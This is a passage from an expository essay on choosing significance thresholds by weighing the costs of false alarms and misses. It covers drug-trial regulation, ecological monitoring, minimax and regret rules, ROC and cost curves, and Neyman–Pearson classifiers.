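A trial with α fixed at 2.5% also reaches a weighted average of 0.05 with 78 patients per arm, because at that size the convention implies a k of about 3.5, close to the intended 3. A stricter target of 0.025 requires 114 patients per arm if α can be lowered and 123 if it stays at 2.5%. With α fixed at that level, no number of patients can bring the weighted average below 0.019, because false alarms alone contribute that much.

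Grieve's target of 0.05 needs its own justification, and it leaves out the cost of extra patients. Isakov and colleagues include that cost in their model, so they can calculate the best sample size. In their model for pancreatic cancer, a designer who had to keep α at 2.5% but could choose n freely would recruit about 2,090 patients per arm, twice the best number. The expected cost would be 35% above the minimum, mostly because of the longer delay.

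Maier and Lakens (2022) wrote software that finds the best α numerically, for researchers who want to justify the level they use. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, the guide to their R package, gives an example of 2,000 studies with 64 participants per group. Half of the studies test a real effect, and each of these has 80% power at an α of 5%. On average, 50 of the 2,000 studies produce a false alarm and 200 produce a miss.

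Minimising the total instead gives an α of about 10% and a miss rate of about 12%, for roughly 220 errors. Alternatively, researchers could accept 250 errors and use just under 60 participants per group. Both savings are modest, and both calculations treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. Researchers who consider a false discovery three times as bad as a missed one would have no reason to double their α.

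### Monitoring animals and their habitats

Ecologists often cannot choose the sample size, because the number of lakes or years of records is limited. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge and colleagues take the sample size as given and re-analyse three published data sets. The first compares tadpole numbers in eight lakes that never had fish with those in three lakes from which people had removed introduced trout three years earlier. The second relates gene activity in muscle to aerobic capacity in 43 men. The third is a textbook comparison of crop yields on three types of soil, with ten fields of each.

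For each data set, they assume that the null and alternative hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, pick an effect worth detecting, and search for the α that minimises the cost-weighted average of the Type I and Type II error rates.

| Data (p-value) | Effect to detect | ω | Best α | Average error at best α | Average error at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadpoles (0.14) | 0.5 SD | 1 | 0.323 | 0.443 | 0.474 |
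| Tadpoles (0.14) | 1.5 SD | 1 | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.272 |
| Genes (0.0012) | 25% of variance | 1 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Genes (0.0012) | 75% of variance | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
| Crops (0.025) | Soils vary as much as fields | 4 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Crops (0.025) | Soils vary as much as fields | 1 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Crops (0.025) | Soils vary as much as fields | 1/4 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

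The conclusion changes in several rows. The original tadpole study reported no significant difference between the lakes, but its p-value of 0.14 is below the best α for every effect size that Mudge and colleagues try. They add that three lakes are too few for a strong conclusion. Even the best test for a difference of half a standard deviation is wrong 44% of the time, only slightly less often than a coin toss.

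In the crop data, a p-value of 0.025 counts as a signal only when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. A 16-fold change in the cost ratio changes the best α about fourfold.

The effect size matters far more in the gene data. The best α is 5.3% if the analyst wants to detect a relationship that explains 25% of the variance, but about 0.003% if only a relationship that explains 75% would matter. The observed relationship explains 22%. With the larger target, the analyst decides "no signal" because 22% is closer to 0% than to 75%. That decision is sensible if only such a large effect matters, but it does not mean that the relationship is absent. Mudge and colleagues insist that analysts choose the effect size before seeing the data. They suggest reporting results for small, medium and large effects when nobody can defend a single figure.

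Mudge makes a similar case about Canada's Environmental Effects Monitoring programme in *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2012). Choosing α separately for each study would have lowered the programme's combined error rates, and using 0.05 for every study implied different error costs in different studies.

When a species is declining, the costs of the two errors can be so unequal that testing is hardly worthwhile. Field and colleagues (2004), in *Minimizing the cost of environmental management decisions by optimizing statistical thresholds*, chose α to minimise the combined cost of monitoring and management. For an economically valuable koala population, the best decision was to start the recovery programme without waiting for a statistically significant decline. Deciding at α = 0.05 had an expected cost more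 than $5 million higher.

A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose a needless recovery programme costs $1 million, failing to act on a real decline costs $20 million, and the chance of a decline is 50%. Counts of wild animals are noisy, so suppose the survey has a separation of 1. At α = 0.05 the managers would miss 74% of declines, for an expected cost of $7.4 million. Always acting has an expected cost of $0.5 million. The test with the lowest expected cost has α = 0.994 and saves less than $1,000 compared with always acting, so a survey that costs more than $1,000 is not worth running for this decision.

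### What regulators allow

ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, allows some variation in α. Grieve points out that it allows the choice to depend on two considerations, how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and what impact the results are meant to have. Plausibility corresponds to the base rate, and impact corresponds at least partly to the costs.

In practice FDA rarely departs from the convention. According to its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, conventional trials almost always limit the one-sided false-alarm rate to 2.5% across all primary and secondary measures together. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that FDA had published Bayesian guidance for medical devices in 2010 but had held back on drugs. A Bayesian trial usually counts as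 successful if the posterior probability of a sufficient benefit is above some cutoff, and FDA describes three ways to set that cutoff.

1. The sponsor can choose the cutoff so that the false-alarm rate is still, typically, 2.5%. FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains no relevant outside information, or when the Bayesian method serves only to run a complex adaptive trial.
2. If the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, the sponsor and FDA can read the posterior probability directly and decide how large a chance of an ineffective drug is acceptable.
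3. They can choose the cutoff that minimises expected loss. The loss may reflect the harm from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one, the drug's safety, the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments.

The third option is the rule that Isakov and colleagues propose, although FDA gives no figures for the losses. The second option also implies a cost ratio. FDA's example is a 98% posterior probability that the drug is effective. Someone who requires at least that probability treats approving an ineffective drug as 49 times as bad as rejecting an effective one, because 0.98/0.02 is 49.

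A statistician writing in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) found it discouraging that FDA's first listed option is calibrating to the conventional false-alarm rate. Grieve gives a mathematical reason for concern. In a simple two-arm trial, holding the false-alarm rate at exactly the conventional level forces the analyst to ignore the prior completely, so the Bayesian rule becomes the ordinary test. FDA avoids this contradiction by reserving calibration mainly for trials that do not combine several sources of evidence. A sponsor who wants to skip calibration still needs FDA's agreement, and none of this permits the sponsor of a conventional trial to use an α of 28%.

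### Who bears the costs and who chooses the weights

A single cost ratio combines harms to different people. In Isakov and colleagues' model, trial participants suffer the side effects of a useless drug during the trial, while everyone with the disease is harmed by a delay in getting a useful one. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that this approach can mean weighing small benefits to many patients against devastating harm to a few. They also expect people to disagree about the weights. For example, a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about dangerous side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for wrongful-death lawsuits.

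They propose that FDA create an advisory board of patients, and possibly caregivers, doctors, executives and policymakers, to estimate the costs of both errors. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) take their weights from patients' preferences. Patients are a better source than a disability score for how much risk they would accept, but those answers leave out costs to other people.

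Drug companies also profit from approval whether or not a drug works, so they gain from a high α. Under the published weights for pancreatic cancer, the best rule in a trial with fewer than about 600 patients per arm would approve some drugs that did slightly worse than placebo. A company that could choose n and then apply the rule would therefore benefit from running a small trial. Companies would also have more reason to test drugs that probably don't work, which would lower the base rate that the calculation assumes. A regulator can prevent the first problem by fixing n and α together in advance, but has to keep revising the base rate to deal with the second.

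In environmental testing, by contrast, a mining company that has to test for damage benefits if the test misses it, and a fixed α of 5% lets the company reduce the chance of detection by taking few samples. Mudge and colleagues question whether regulators should encourage such low-powered studies. Under their method a small sample raises the best α, as it did for the tadpoles, so the company gains less by collecting little data.

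Interested parties can also influence the threshold through their choice of effect size. Grieve notes that the international guideline allows either the smallest effect that matters to patients or the effect that the sponsor expects. Suppose that in the restless-legs trial these are 2 and 4 points. With 64 patients per arm, even prior odds and a cost ratio of 3, the best α is 6.9% for a 2-point effect and 3.6% for a 4-point effect. Both choices are defensible, so the sponsor should have to choose one before the trial begins.

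### When a wrong weight matters little

People who disagree about costs can check whether the disagreement affects the decision by calculating the cutoff for each cost ratio. Suppose half of drugs work, and one panel member thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss while another thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In the 64-patient trial, their cutoffs are observed differences of 2.55 and 0.85 points, so they disagree only about results between those values. Such results occur for 24% of useless drugs and 14% of drugs with a 4-point benefit. With 200 patients per arm, the cutoffs are 2.18 and 1.63 points, and the two members disagree about fewer than 2% of drugs of either kind.

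The same approach gives the extra expected cost of setting ω wrongly. The next table shows this for an analyst who sets ω at 3 when the true value is 1 or 9 and the base rate is one half. The extra cost is in units of the cost of one miss, with the percentage increase over the minimum in brackets.

| Patients per arm | True ω is 1 | True ω is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.082 (26%) | 0.117 (24%) |
| 64 | 0.015 (20%) | 0.042 (22%) |
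| 200 | 0.001 (17%) | 0.003 (18%) |

The percentage hardly changes with the size of the trial, but it applies to a much smaller total when the data are good. With 200 patients per arm, a threefold mistake in ω adds so little loss that arguing further about ω is probably a waste of time. With 8 per arm, it adds a loss of about a tenth of a miss per trial, and the panel would do better to collect more data than to refine its weights.

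Mistakes about the base rate affect k in the same way, because k is the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds against a signal. An analyst who sets both three times too low makes k nine times too low. If k should be 9, the analyst uses 1, and the expected cost with 64 patients per arm is about twice the minimum.

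## Choosing a threshold when base rates or costs are unknown

The formula k = ω(1 − π)/π requires a cost ratio and a base rate, and an analyst may lack either one. An analyst who knows the costs but not the base rate can limit the worst-case loss. One who knows only a range for the costs can limit the loss from guessing them wrongly. One who knows nothing definite about the costs can compare tests or cap one error rate instead of assigning costs to both kinds of error.

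### Known costs and an unknown base rate

Suppose that in the restless-legs trial a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, so ω is 1/10, but nobody knows the base rate π, the share of such drugs that work. For any cutoff, the expected cost ω(1 − π)α + πβ is a straight line in π, running from ωα when no drug works to β when every drug works. The line is highest at one of its ends, so the worst-case expected cost is the larger of ωα and β.

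Raising the cutoff lowers ωα and raises β. As long as the two differ, the analyst can reduce the larger one by moving the cutoff. The minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case expected cost, is therefore the likelihood-ratio test at which

ωα = β.

For the trial, this means solving Φ(−c)/10 = Φ(c − 2.83), which can be done by trial and error in a spreadsheet. The cutoff is c = 0.80, an observed difference of 1.13 points, with α ≈ 0.21 and β ≈ 0.021. The expected cost is then 0.021 (in units of one miss) whatever share of drugs work. With discrete data, there may be no cutoff that makes the two sides equal, and the analyst then has to randomise at the threshold.

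Another way to find this rule is to compute the lowest achievable expected cost at each base rate π. That cost is zero when π is 0 or 1, because the analyst already knows the answer, and it rises to a peak in between. The base rate at the peak is called the least favourable one, and the minimax rule is the test with the lowest expected cost at that base rate. In the trial, the least favourable base rate is 36%, which gives a threshold k of 0.18.

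The next table compares the minimax rule with the best test for someone who believes that only one drug in 100 works.

| Drugs that work | Lowest possible expected cost | Minimax rule | Best test for a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 36% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.137 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.246 |

Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for problems in which there is no prior distribution or the analyst does not know it, and he modelled such problems as games against Nature. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a set of lecture slides on radar detection, describes the opponent as an adversary who knows which detector the engineer would use for each base rate and picks the base rate with the highest expected cost. The engineer's best reply is to design for this least favourable base rate, which guarantees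 that the expected cost never exceeds its value there. The argument suits radar because an enemy who learns how a detector works can choose how often to send aircraft.

The main objection to the minimax rule is that it sets the threshold for a base rate that nobody may believe, even though no opponent controls how often drugs work. If everyone familiar with restless legs syndrome thinks that about one drug in 100 works, designing the test for 36% makes the expected cost five times as high as it needs to be. But if the experts are wrong, the expected cost of a test designed for their 1% could reach 0.27, about 13 times the minimax guarantee (last column of the table).

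An analyst who knows something about the base rate can compromise by guarding only against plausible values. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, call this the Γ-minimax criterion, where Γ is the set of priors under consideration. If the base rate is between 1% and 20%, the hardest value is 20%, because it is closest to the peak. The best test for 20% requires an observed difference of 1.54 points and has an α of 0.14. Its expected cost is at most 0.019 across the range and falls to 0.014 at a base rate of 1%.

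Savage defended the minimax rule differently, as a basis for agreement. Suppose the specialists in a group have the same costs but different opinions about the base rate, and each judges a test by its expected cost under their own opinion. If every possible opinion has a supporter, the highest expected cost that any member calculates is the test's worst case, which the minimax rule minimizes. When that cost is small, Savage wrote, "no member will feel that the suggestion is a serious mistake". Frank Anscombe, who reviewed the book in 1956, knew of no other intelligent attempt to justify the minimax principle. Savage did not expect every group to accept the rule for every problem.

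The agreement also has to be binding before the data arrive. Suppose the observed difference in the trial is 1.2 points, just enough for approval under the minimax rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so a member who initially put the probability that the drug works at 1% will lower it to 0.2%. With these error costs, approval makes sense only if that probability is above 9%, so the member will want to withdraw from the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that preanalysis plans, in which researchers register their tests in advance, strengthen the commitment.

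The minimax rule also changes what a conventional design implies about costs. Armstrong and colleagues apply the rule to the common choice of α = 0.05 and 80% power, and infer that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, because the miss rate of 0.20 is four times the false-alarm rate of 0.05. Dividing the error rates this way is correct under minimax but not under expected cost. At even prior odds, the same one-sided design implies a cost ratio of 2.7 under expected cost. The two methods give the same ratio only if about 60% of the effects that researchers test are real, because that is the least favourable base rate for this design.

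### Costs known only within a range

Suppose that half of such drugs work, and that advisers put the cost ratio ω between 1/10 and 3. As with the two panel members earlier, the analyst should first find the cutoff at each end of the range: 0.85 points (α = 0.27) for ω = 1/10 and 2.55 points (α = 0.04) for ω = 3. The choice of ω changes the decision only if the result falls between these cutoffs, but an analyst who has to fix the rule before the trial still needs a single cutoff.

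Minimax is little help here. For any cutoff, a higher ω means a higher expected cost, so the worst case is always ω = 3. The minimax analyst would use k = 3 and ignore the advisers who think misses are worse.

Regret is a better measure of a wrong guess. The regret of a test at a given cost ratio is its expected cost minus the lowest expected cost that an analyst who knew the ratio could have achieved with the same data. The minimax regret rule has the smallest worst-case regret. In this problem the regret is always largest at one end of the range, so the analyst needs to consider only ω = 1/10 and ω = 3. The lowest expected costs there are 0.0202 and 0.1298. Making the two regrets equal gives

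½(0.1α + β) − 0.0202 = ½(3α + β) − 0.1298.

The miss rate β cancels and leaves α = 0.076. The cutoff is then an observed difference of 2.03 points, where the miss rate is 0.082 and k is 1.06.

| Threshold | Regret if ω is 1/10 | Regret if ω is 3 | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1/10 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| k = 1.06 (minimax regret) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| k = 3 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| k = 4.7 (conventional α = 0.025) | 0.077 | 0.004 | 0.077 |

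The minimax-regret cutoff depends on which cost the analyst holds fixed. The table fixes the cost of a miss at 1 unit and lets the cost of a false alarm vary. If the advisers instead agree about the cost of a false alarm and disagree about the cost of a miss, the same range of ratios gives a cutoff of 1.40 points and an α of 0.16, because errors then cost the most when the cost of a miss is high. The analyst should therefore find out which cost the advisers disagree about before using minimax regret.

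An analyst willing to assign probabilities to the cost ratio can minimize expected cost instead of using regret. With the cost of a miss fixed, expected cost is linear in ω, so the best cutoff depends only on the average ω. If ω is equally likely to be 1/10 or 3, the average is 1.55 and the cutoff is 2.22 points.

### Losses that grow with the effect

So far the loss from each error has not depended on the size of the effect. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, make the loss proportional to the effect. They define regret as the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the difference in average outcome between the two treatments. Regret is thus measured against always choosing the better treatment, rather than against the best possible performance with limited data.

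Manski and Tetenov use the example of a trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir in patients with severe COVID-19. Nineteen of the 99 patients who received the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who had standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators reported no benefit. Manski and Tetenov asked how well doctors would do if they adopted a new treatment only when a trial of this size gave a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. Suppose mortality is 25% under standard care and 15% with the new treatment. The trial would miss the benefit 57.4% of the time, so the regret is 0.574 × 0.10, or about 5.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. If the new treatment's mortality is 20%, the trial would miss the benefit 86.8% of the time, but the regret falls to 4.3 deaths per 100 because the missed benefit is half as large.

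The empirical success rule is an alternative to the significance test that adopts whichever treatment had the better average outcome in the trial. With mortality rates of 25% and 20%, this rule picks the worse treatment 21.2% of the time, for a regret of 1.1 deaths per 100. Over all possible mortality rates, and with 100 patients per arm, the largest regret is 7.1 deaths per 100 for the significance test and 1.2 for the empirical success rule. The significance test would need about 4,000 patients per arm to do as well as the empirical success rule does with 100.

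In the restless-legs trial, the empirical success rule approves the drug if the observed difference is above zero, and its largest regret is 0.24 points on the severity scale. For the conventional cutoff of 1.96, the largest regret is 1.45 points, which occurs when the true benefit is 2.3 points and the trial misses it 62% of the time. At the planned benefit of 4 points, the cutoff's regret is only 0.77 points. An acceptable miss rate at the planned effect is therefore a poor guide to the losses at other effects, as Tetenov (2017) argues in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*.

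The empirical success rule approves half of all drugs that do nothing. In this framework, those approvals cause no loss, because patients do equally well on either treatment. This holds only if the measured outcome includes everything that matters, such as side effects and price. If the side effects of the restless-legs drug were as bad as 1 point of severity, the analyst should approve it only if the observed difference exceeds 1 point, a threshold that approves 24% of drugs that do nothing for the syndrome. Manski and Tetenov attach similar conditions. They defend equal treatment of old and new drugs for COVID-19 because trials had not established the standard care either, and they assume that investigators report all outcomes relevant to patients and have no financial conflict of interest.

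Someone who wants to protect patients from harmful new treatments can give more weight to the regret from adopting a worse treatment. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, multiplies this regret by a factor K. Equal weights lead to the empirical success rule. Armstrong and colleagues report that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a K of 102.4. By the same calculation, the 2.5% level requires about 280. Both are much higher than the ratio of 4 that Armstrong and colleagues derived from fixed costs, because the loss from a false alarm is tiny here when the new treatment is only slightly worse. So how cautious the convention is depends heavily on how losses vary with the effect.

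Minimax regret is open to the same objection as minimax. The significance test's regret is largest when mortality is 66.1% under standard care and 54.8% with the new treatment, far above the rates in the actual trial. But the test also does much worse than the empirical success rule at realistic mortality rates, so its disadvantage does not depend on the extreme case.

### Comparing tests when the costs are unknown

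Someone evaluating diagnostic tests for use in many hospitals may not know the error costs or base rates in any of them. They can still rule out some tests and say when each of the others is best. For example, there might be three tests for a disease, each giving only a yes or a no.

| Test | False-alarm rate α | Power | Miss rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 30% |
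| C | 40% | 90% | 10% |

None of the three dominates another, because each increase in power comes with more false alarms. But a hospital that used A for a random third of its patients and C for the rest would have a false-alarm rate of 30% and a power of 80%. That beats B, which has the same false-alarm rate and a power of 70%.

B lies below the straight line that joins A and C on the ROC plot, so it is never the best test. Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett used this geometry to compare classifiers when costs and base rates are uncertain. They draw the convex hull, the upper boundary formed by joining the best tests with straight lines, and discard every test below it. The slopes of the hull show when each remaining test is best. Here the line from the bottom left corner to A has a slope of 6, the line from A to C a slope of 1, and the line from C to the top right corner a slope of 1/6. So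 A is best when ω(1 − π)/π is between 1 and 6, and C is best when it is between 1/6 and 1. A hospital should call nobody ill when it is above 6, and everybody ill when it is below 1/6.

A hull shows which test is cheapest but not by how much. Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed, show the difference directly. The horizontal axis is

q = π / [π + ω(1 − π)],

the share of the total possible cost that comes from misses, and the vertical axis is the normalised expected cost (1 − q)α + qβ. Each test is a straight line from its false-alarm rate at q = 0 to its miss rate at q = 1. Test A runs from 0.10 to 0.40, C runs from 0.40 to 0.10, and B is flat at 0.30. A and C cross at q = 0.5, where both cost 0.25. At q = 0.25, A costs 0.175 and C costs 0.325, so a hospital in that position would nearly double its losses by choosing C.

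Doctors often find it easier to think about a patient's risk than about a ratio of costs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006 with this in mind. Their horizontal axis is the threshold probability, the risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would be undecided about treatment. Someone with a threshold probability of 10% accepts nine needless treatments for every case treated, so ω is 1/9. The vertical axis is the net benefit,

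net benefit = π × power − ω(1 − π)α,

which equals the base rate minus the expected cost. With a base rate of 20%, the net benefits are as follows.

| Threshold probability | ω | A | B | C | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 30% | 3/7 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.043 | −0.143 |

Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold probability of 10%, C improves on treating everyone by 0.033, which is equivalent to finding 33 more cases per 1,000 patients with no additional false alarms. A is no better than treating everyone at this threshold, even though it detects the disease far better than chance. If all reasonable doctors have threshold probabilities below 20%, C is the best of the three tests and nobody needs to settle the exact costs. If their thresholds range from 10% to 30%, the choice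 between A and C depends on the costs, which doctors disagree about, and further analysis of the tests will not resolve that disagreement.

Decision curves use the base rate in the population where the analyst measured it, so a hospital with a different base rate has to redraw them. An analyst can draw a cost curve without knowing the base rate, and a reader needs it only to find their own position on the horizontal axis.

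Many researchers instead summarise each test by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a signal scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. A and C both have an AUC of 0.75, although their costs can differ by almost a factor of two. David Hand objected in 2009 that, if the analyst uses the best threshold for each cost ratio, the AUC amounts to an average of expected costs over many cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier being evaluated. He compared this to measuring different people's heights with different rulers.

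The weights that the AUC implicitly gives to different cost ratios can vary greatly between classifiers. With normal curves and even base rates, a classifier with a separation of 1 has 67% of its weight on cost ratios between 1/3 and 3. A classifier with a separation of 2.83 has only 12% there, because most of its scores are strong evidence one way or the other and would be the best cutoff only for someone with extreme cost ratios. But costs depend on the problem rather than the classifier, so Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Peter Flach and colleagues replied that the AUC has a consistent meaning if one doesn't assume that users choose the best threshold. Their argument justifies the AUC as a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, but not as a guide for someone about to choose a threshold.

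### A limit on one error instead of a price on both

An analyst who cannot state the costs may still be able to say how many false alarms are tolerable. Nowak gives this as the engineering case for the Neyman–Pearson approach, which requires only a maximum for one error rate. That maximum is sometimes easier to specify than base rates or costs. According to the Purdue slides, radar engineers have trouble estimating both the ratio of the losses and the probability that a target is present. However, a radar operator knows roughly how many false alarms a crew can investigate in an hour.

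Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, makes a similar case for medicine. The consequences of a wrong diagnosis include anxiety and pain, which are hard to assign exact costs, so clinicians fix the accuracy for one group of patients and maximise it for the other. Statisticians were studying this problem by 1950. Machine learning researchers took it up in the early 2000s as Neyman–Pearson classification, which seeks the classifier that makes the fewest errors of one kind while keeping the other kind within a limit. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) presents it as one of two ways to handle errors of unequal importance, the other being to assign a cost to each kind of error.

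The limit can apply to either false alarms or misses. In cancer screening it often applies to misses, because a missed tumour is worse than a needless biopsy. The examples below limit false alarms, but the same reasoning applies to limiting misses.

A limit on α is practical when the base rate varies, because neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate depends on the base rate. A classifier that meets its limit in one hospital will also meet it in another where the disease is rarer, provided that healthy patients' scores have the same distribution in both. The threshold that minimizes expected cost would have to change between the two hospitals, even if the cost of each error stayed the same.

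### Why a learned classifier needs a safety margin

The lemma assumes that the distributions are known, but someone building a classifier has only examples and can measure the false-alarm rate only on those. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) calls the choice of threshold the key step. It is hard to keep the false-alarm rate within its limit with high probability without missing too many signals.

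Suppose a classifier gives each case a score, and the analyst has set aside 200 cases without a signal that were not used in training. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of them, or 10 cases, the true false-alarm rate will be above 5% more than half the time, because the sample can by chance contain fewer high scores than expected. To be 95% sure that the true rate is 5% or less, the analyst has to choose a threshold that flags at most 4 of the 200. By the binomial distribution, a classifier with a true rate of 5% would flag 4 or fewer less than 5% of the time, but it would flag 5 or fewer more often than that.

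This is the basis of the "umbrella" algorithm that Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li published in 2018. It works with any classifier that produces scores. The next table shows how much the safety margin raises the miss rate if the scores follow two normal curves with a separation of 2.83. If the distributions were known, a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would give a miss rate of 12%.

| Cases without a signal set aside | Most the threshold may flag | Average true false-alarm rate | Miss rate at that rate |
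|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 24% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 13% |

With fewer than 59 cases, no threshold based on these scores gives the guarantee. With 59, the guarantee doubles the miss rate.

Setting cases aside leaves fewer for training, so some methods use the same data for both purposes. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, combine M simple classifiers by a weighted vote and require the measured error on the n training cases without a signal to be at most

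α − κ/√n, where κ = 4√2 × L × √(ln(2M/δ)).

Here δ is the acceptable probability of breaking the limit, and L is the steepest slope of the smooth loss function that they use in place of a count of errors. They prove that the true false-alarm rate is then at most α with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distributions, but it requires a lot of data. With ten classifiers, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, κ is about 13.8, so an analyst with a limit of 5% needs more than 76,000 cases without a signal before the permitted error is above zero.

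To show why they need the smooth loss, Rigollet and Tong construct a problem with two simple classifiers in which counting errors directly and staying strictly below the limit raises the miss rate by at least α, no matter how much data the analyst collects.

Without a margin, a learned classifier tends to exceed its error limit on average, not just in unlucky samples. Huang studies classifiers that compare a weighted sum of biomarkers with a threshold, where both the weights and the threshold are chosen to do best on the training data. In simulations with a target of detecting 95% of cases, the classifier detects exactly that share of the training cases by construction, but a smaller share of new ones. The weights are chosen partly because they happen to suit the training sample, so the measured accuracy is too optimistic. Huang proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) and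 uses that rate to correct it. The analyst repeatedly splits the data in half, fits a classifier to each half, and compares its threshold with the one that would meet the target on the other half. Multiplying the average difference by 2^(−2/3) gives the correction for the full sample.

Huang's correction brings the average error rate to the limit, but any one classifier still has a large chance of exceeding it. A hospital that will use one classifier for years has reason to want the stronger guarantee, even though it means more misses. Someone who trains many classifiers and cares about their overall error rate could reasonably accept control on average.

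### Changed populations, wrong labels and overlapping groups

Safety margins protect against chance in the sample, but not against data that are unrepresentative of the cases the classifier will be used on. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) consider an analyst with plenty of data from one population (the source) but little from the population of interest (the target). A classifier that meets the limit in the source need not meet it in the target. For example, if the scores of healthy patients are 0.3 standard deviations higher in a new hospital, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% in the old one has a rate of 8.9% there. Kalan and colleagues use the target data to work out which limit in the source corresponds to the desired limit in the target, then use the source data to reduce misses. They prove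 that the method does about as well as using the target data alone if the source is irrelevant, and better if it is informative. The false-alarm rate can exceed α by a small amount that shrinks as the target sample grows, so the method does not give the strict guarantee of the umbrella algorithm.

Wrong labels can make the threshold too strict. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that about 5% of the labels in real data sets are incorrect. Suppose that 5% of the cases labelled "no signal" do contain one, and the separation is again 2.83. If the analyst sets the threshold to flag 5% of the cases with that label, most of the flagged cases are real signals. The true false-alarm rate is then only 1.4%, which is within the 5% limit, but the miss rate is 26% instead of 12%, and the analyst cannot see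 that increase.

An earlier method corrected for this but required the analyst to know how often labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rate from the data. They show that this requires an extra assumption, because otherwise different combinations of noise and true distributions can produce exactly the same data. They assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of chosen features of the data. In their simulations and real data sets, the resulting classifiers perform nearly as well as if the analyst had known the true distributions, but they may perform worse if the features are poorly chosen.

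A test that stays within its false-alarm limit can still miss an unacceptable number of cases if the two groups overlap heavily. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) apply the umbrella algorithm to the COMPAS data, which US researchers have used to study predictions of reoffending. They set a false-alarm limit of 25%. In held-out data, the false-alarm rate was typically below that limit, but the miss rate was well above 25%. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because lowering one rate raises the other.

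Rava and Gang let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided for further examination. They prove that the best such rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, leaving cases between them undecided. On the COMPAS data, their procedure typically kept both error rates below 25% among the people it classified. In the restless-legs trial, a similar rule could hold both rates to 2.5% among decided cases by approving drugs with an observed difference above 2.9 points, rejecting those below 1.1 and leaving the rest undecided. About 20% of effective drugs and 20% of ineffective ones would be left undecided. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether undecided cases can wait, as they might for a drug that can be tested in a further trial but not for a bail decision due the same day.

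### Reading the price of a limit

An analyst can limit α without specifying the costs of errors, but any choice of α still implies an exchange rate between misses and false alarms, given by the threshold k. In Huang's analysis, k is the multiplier on the constraint. An analyst who set a limit because the costs were too hard to specify can use k to check whether the limit is reasonable.

The analyst can make this check without knowing the true distributions, by measuring the miss rate at false-alarm limits slightly below and above the chosen one. For a classifier with a separation of 2.83, the miss rate is 14.1% at a limit of 4% and 10.1% at a limit of 6%, so near 5%, raising the limit by one percentage point lowers the miss rate by about two. Small samples make this estimate noisy, and the analyst may have to compare limits that are further apart.

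The next step is to convert the percentages into numbers of people. Suppose the classifier screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. Raising the limit on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% would produce 99 more false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people and find about two more of the 100 who are ill, or roughly 50 false alarms for each extra detection. Someone who would accept 100 needless follow-ups to find one more case should raise the limit, and someone who would accept only 30 should lower it. Both can decide without assigning exact values to anxiety or pain.

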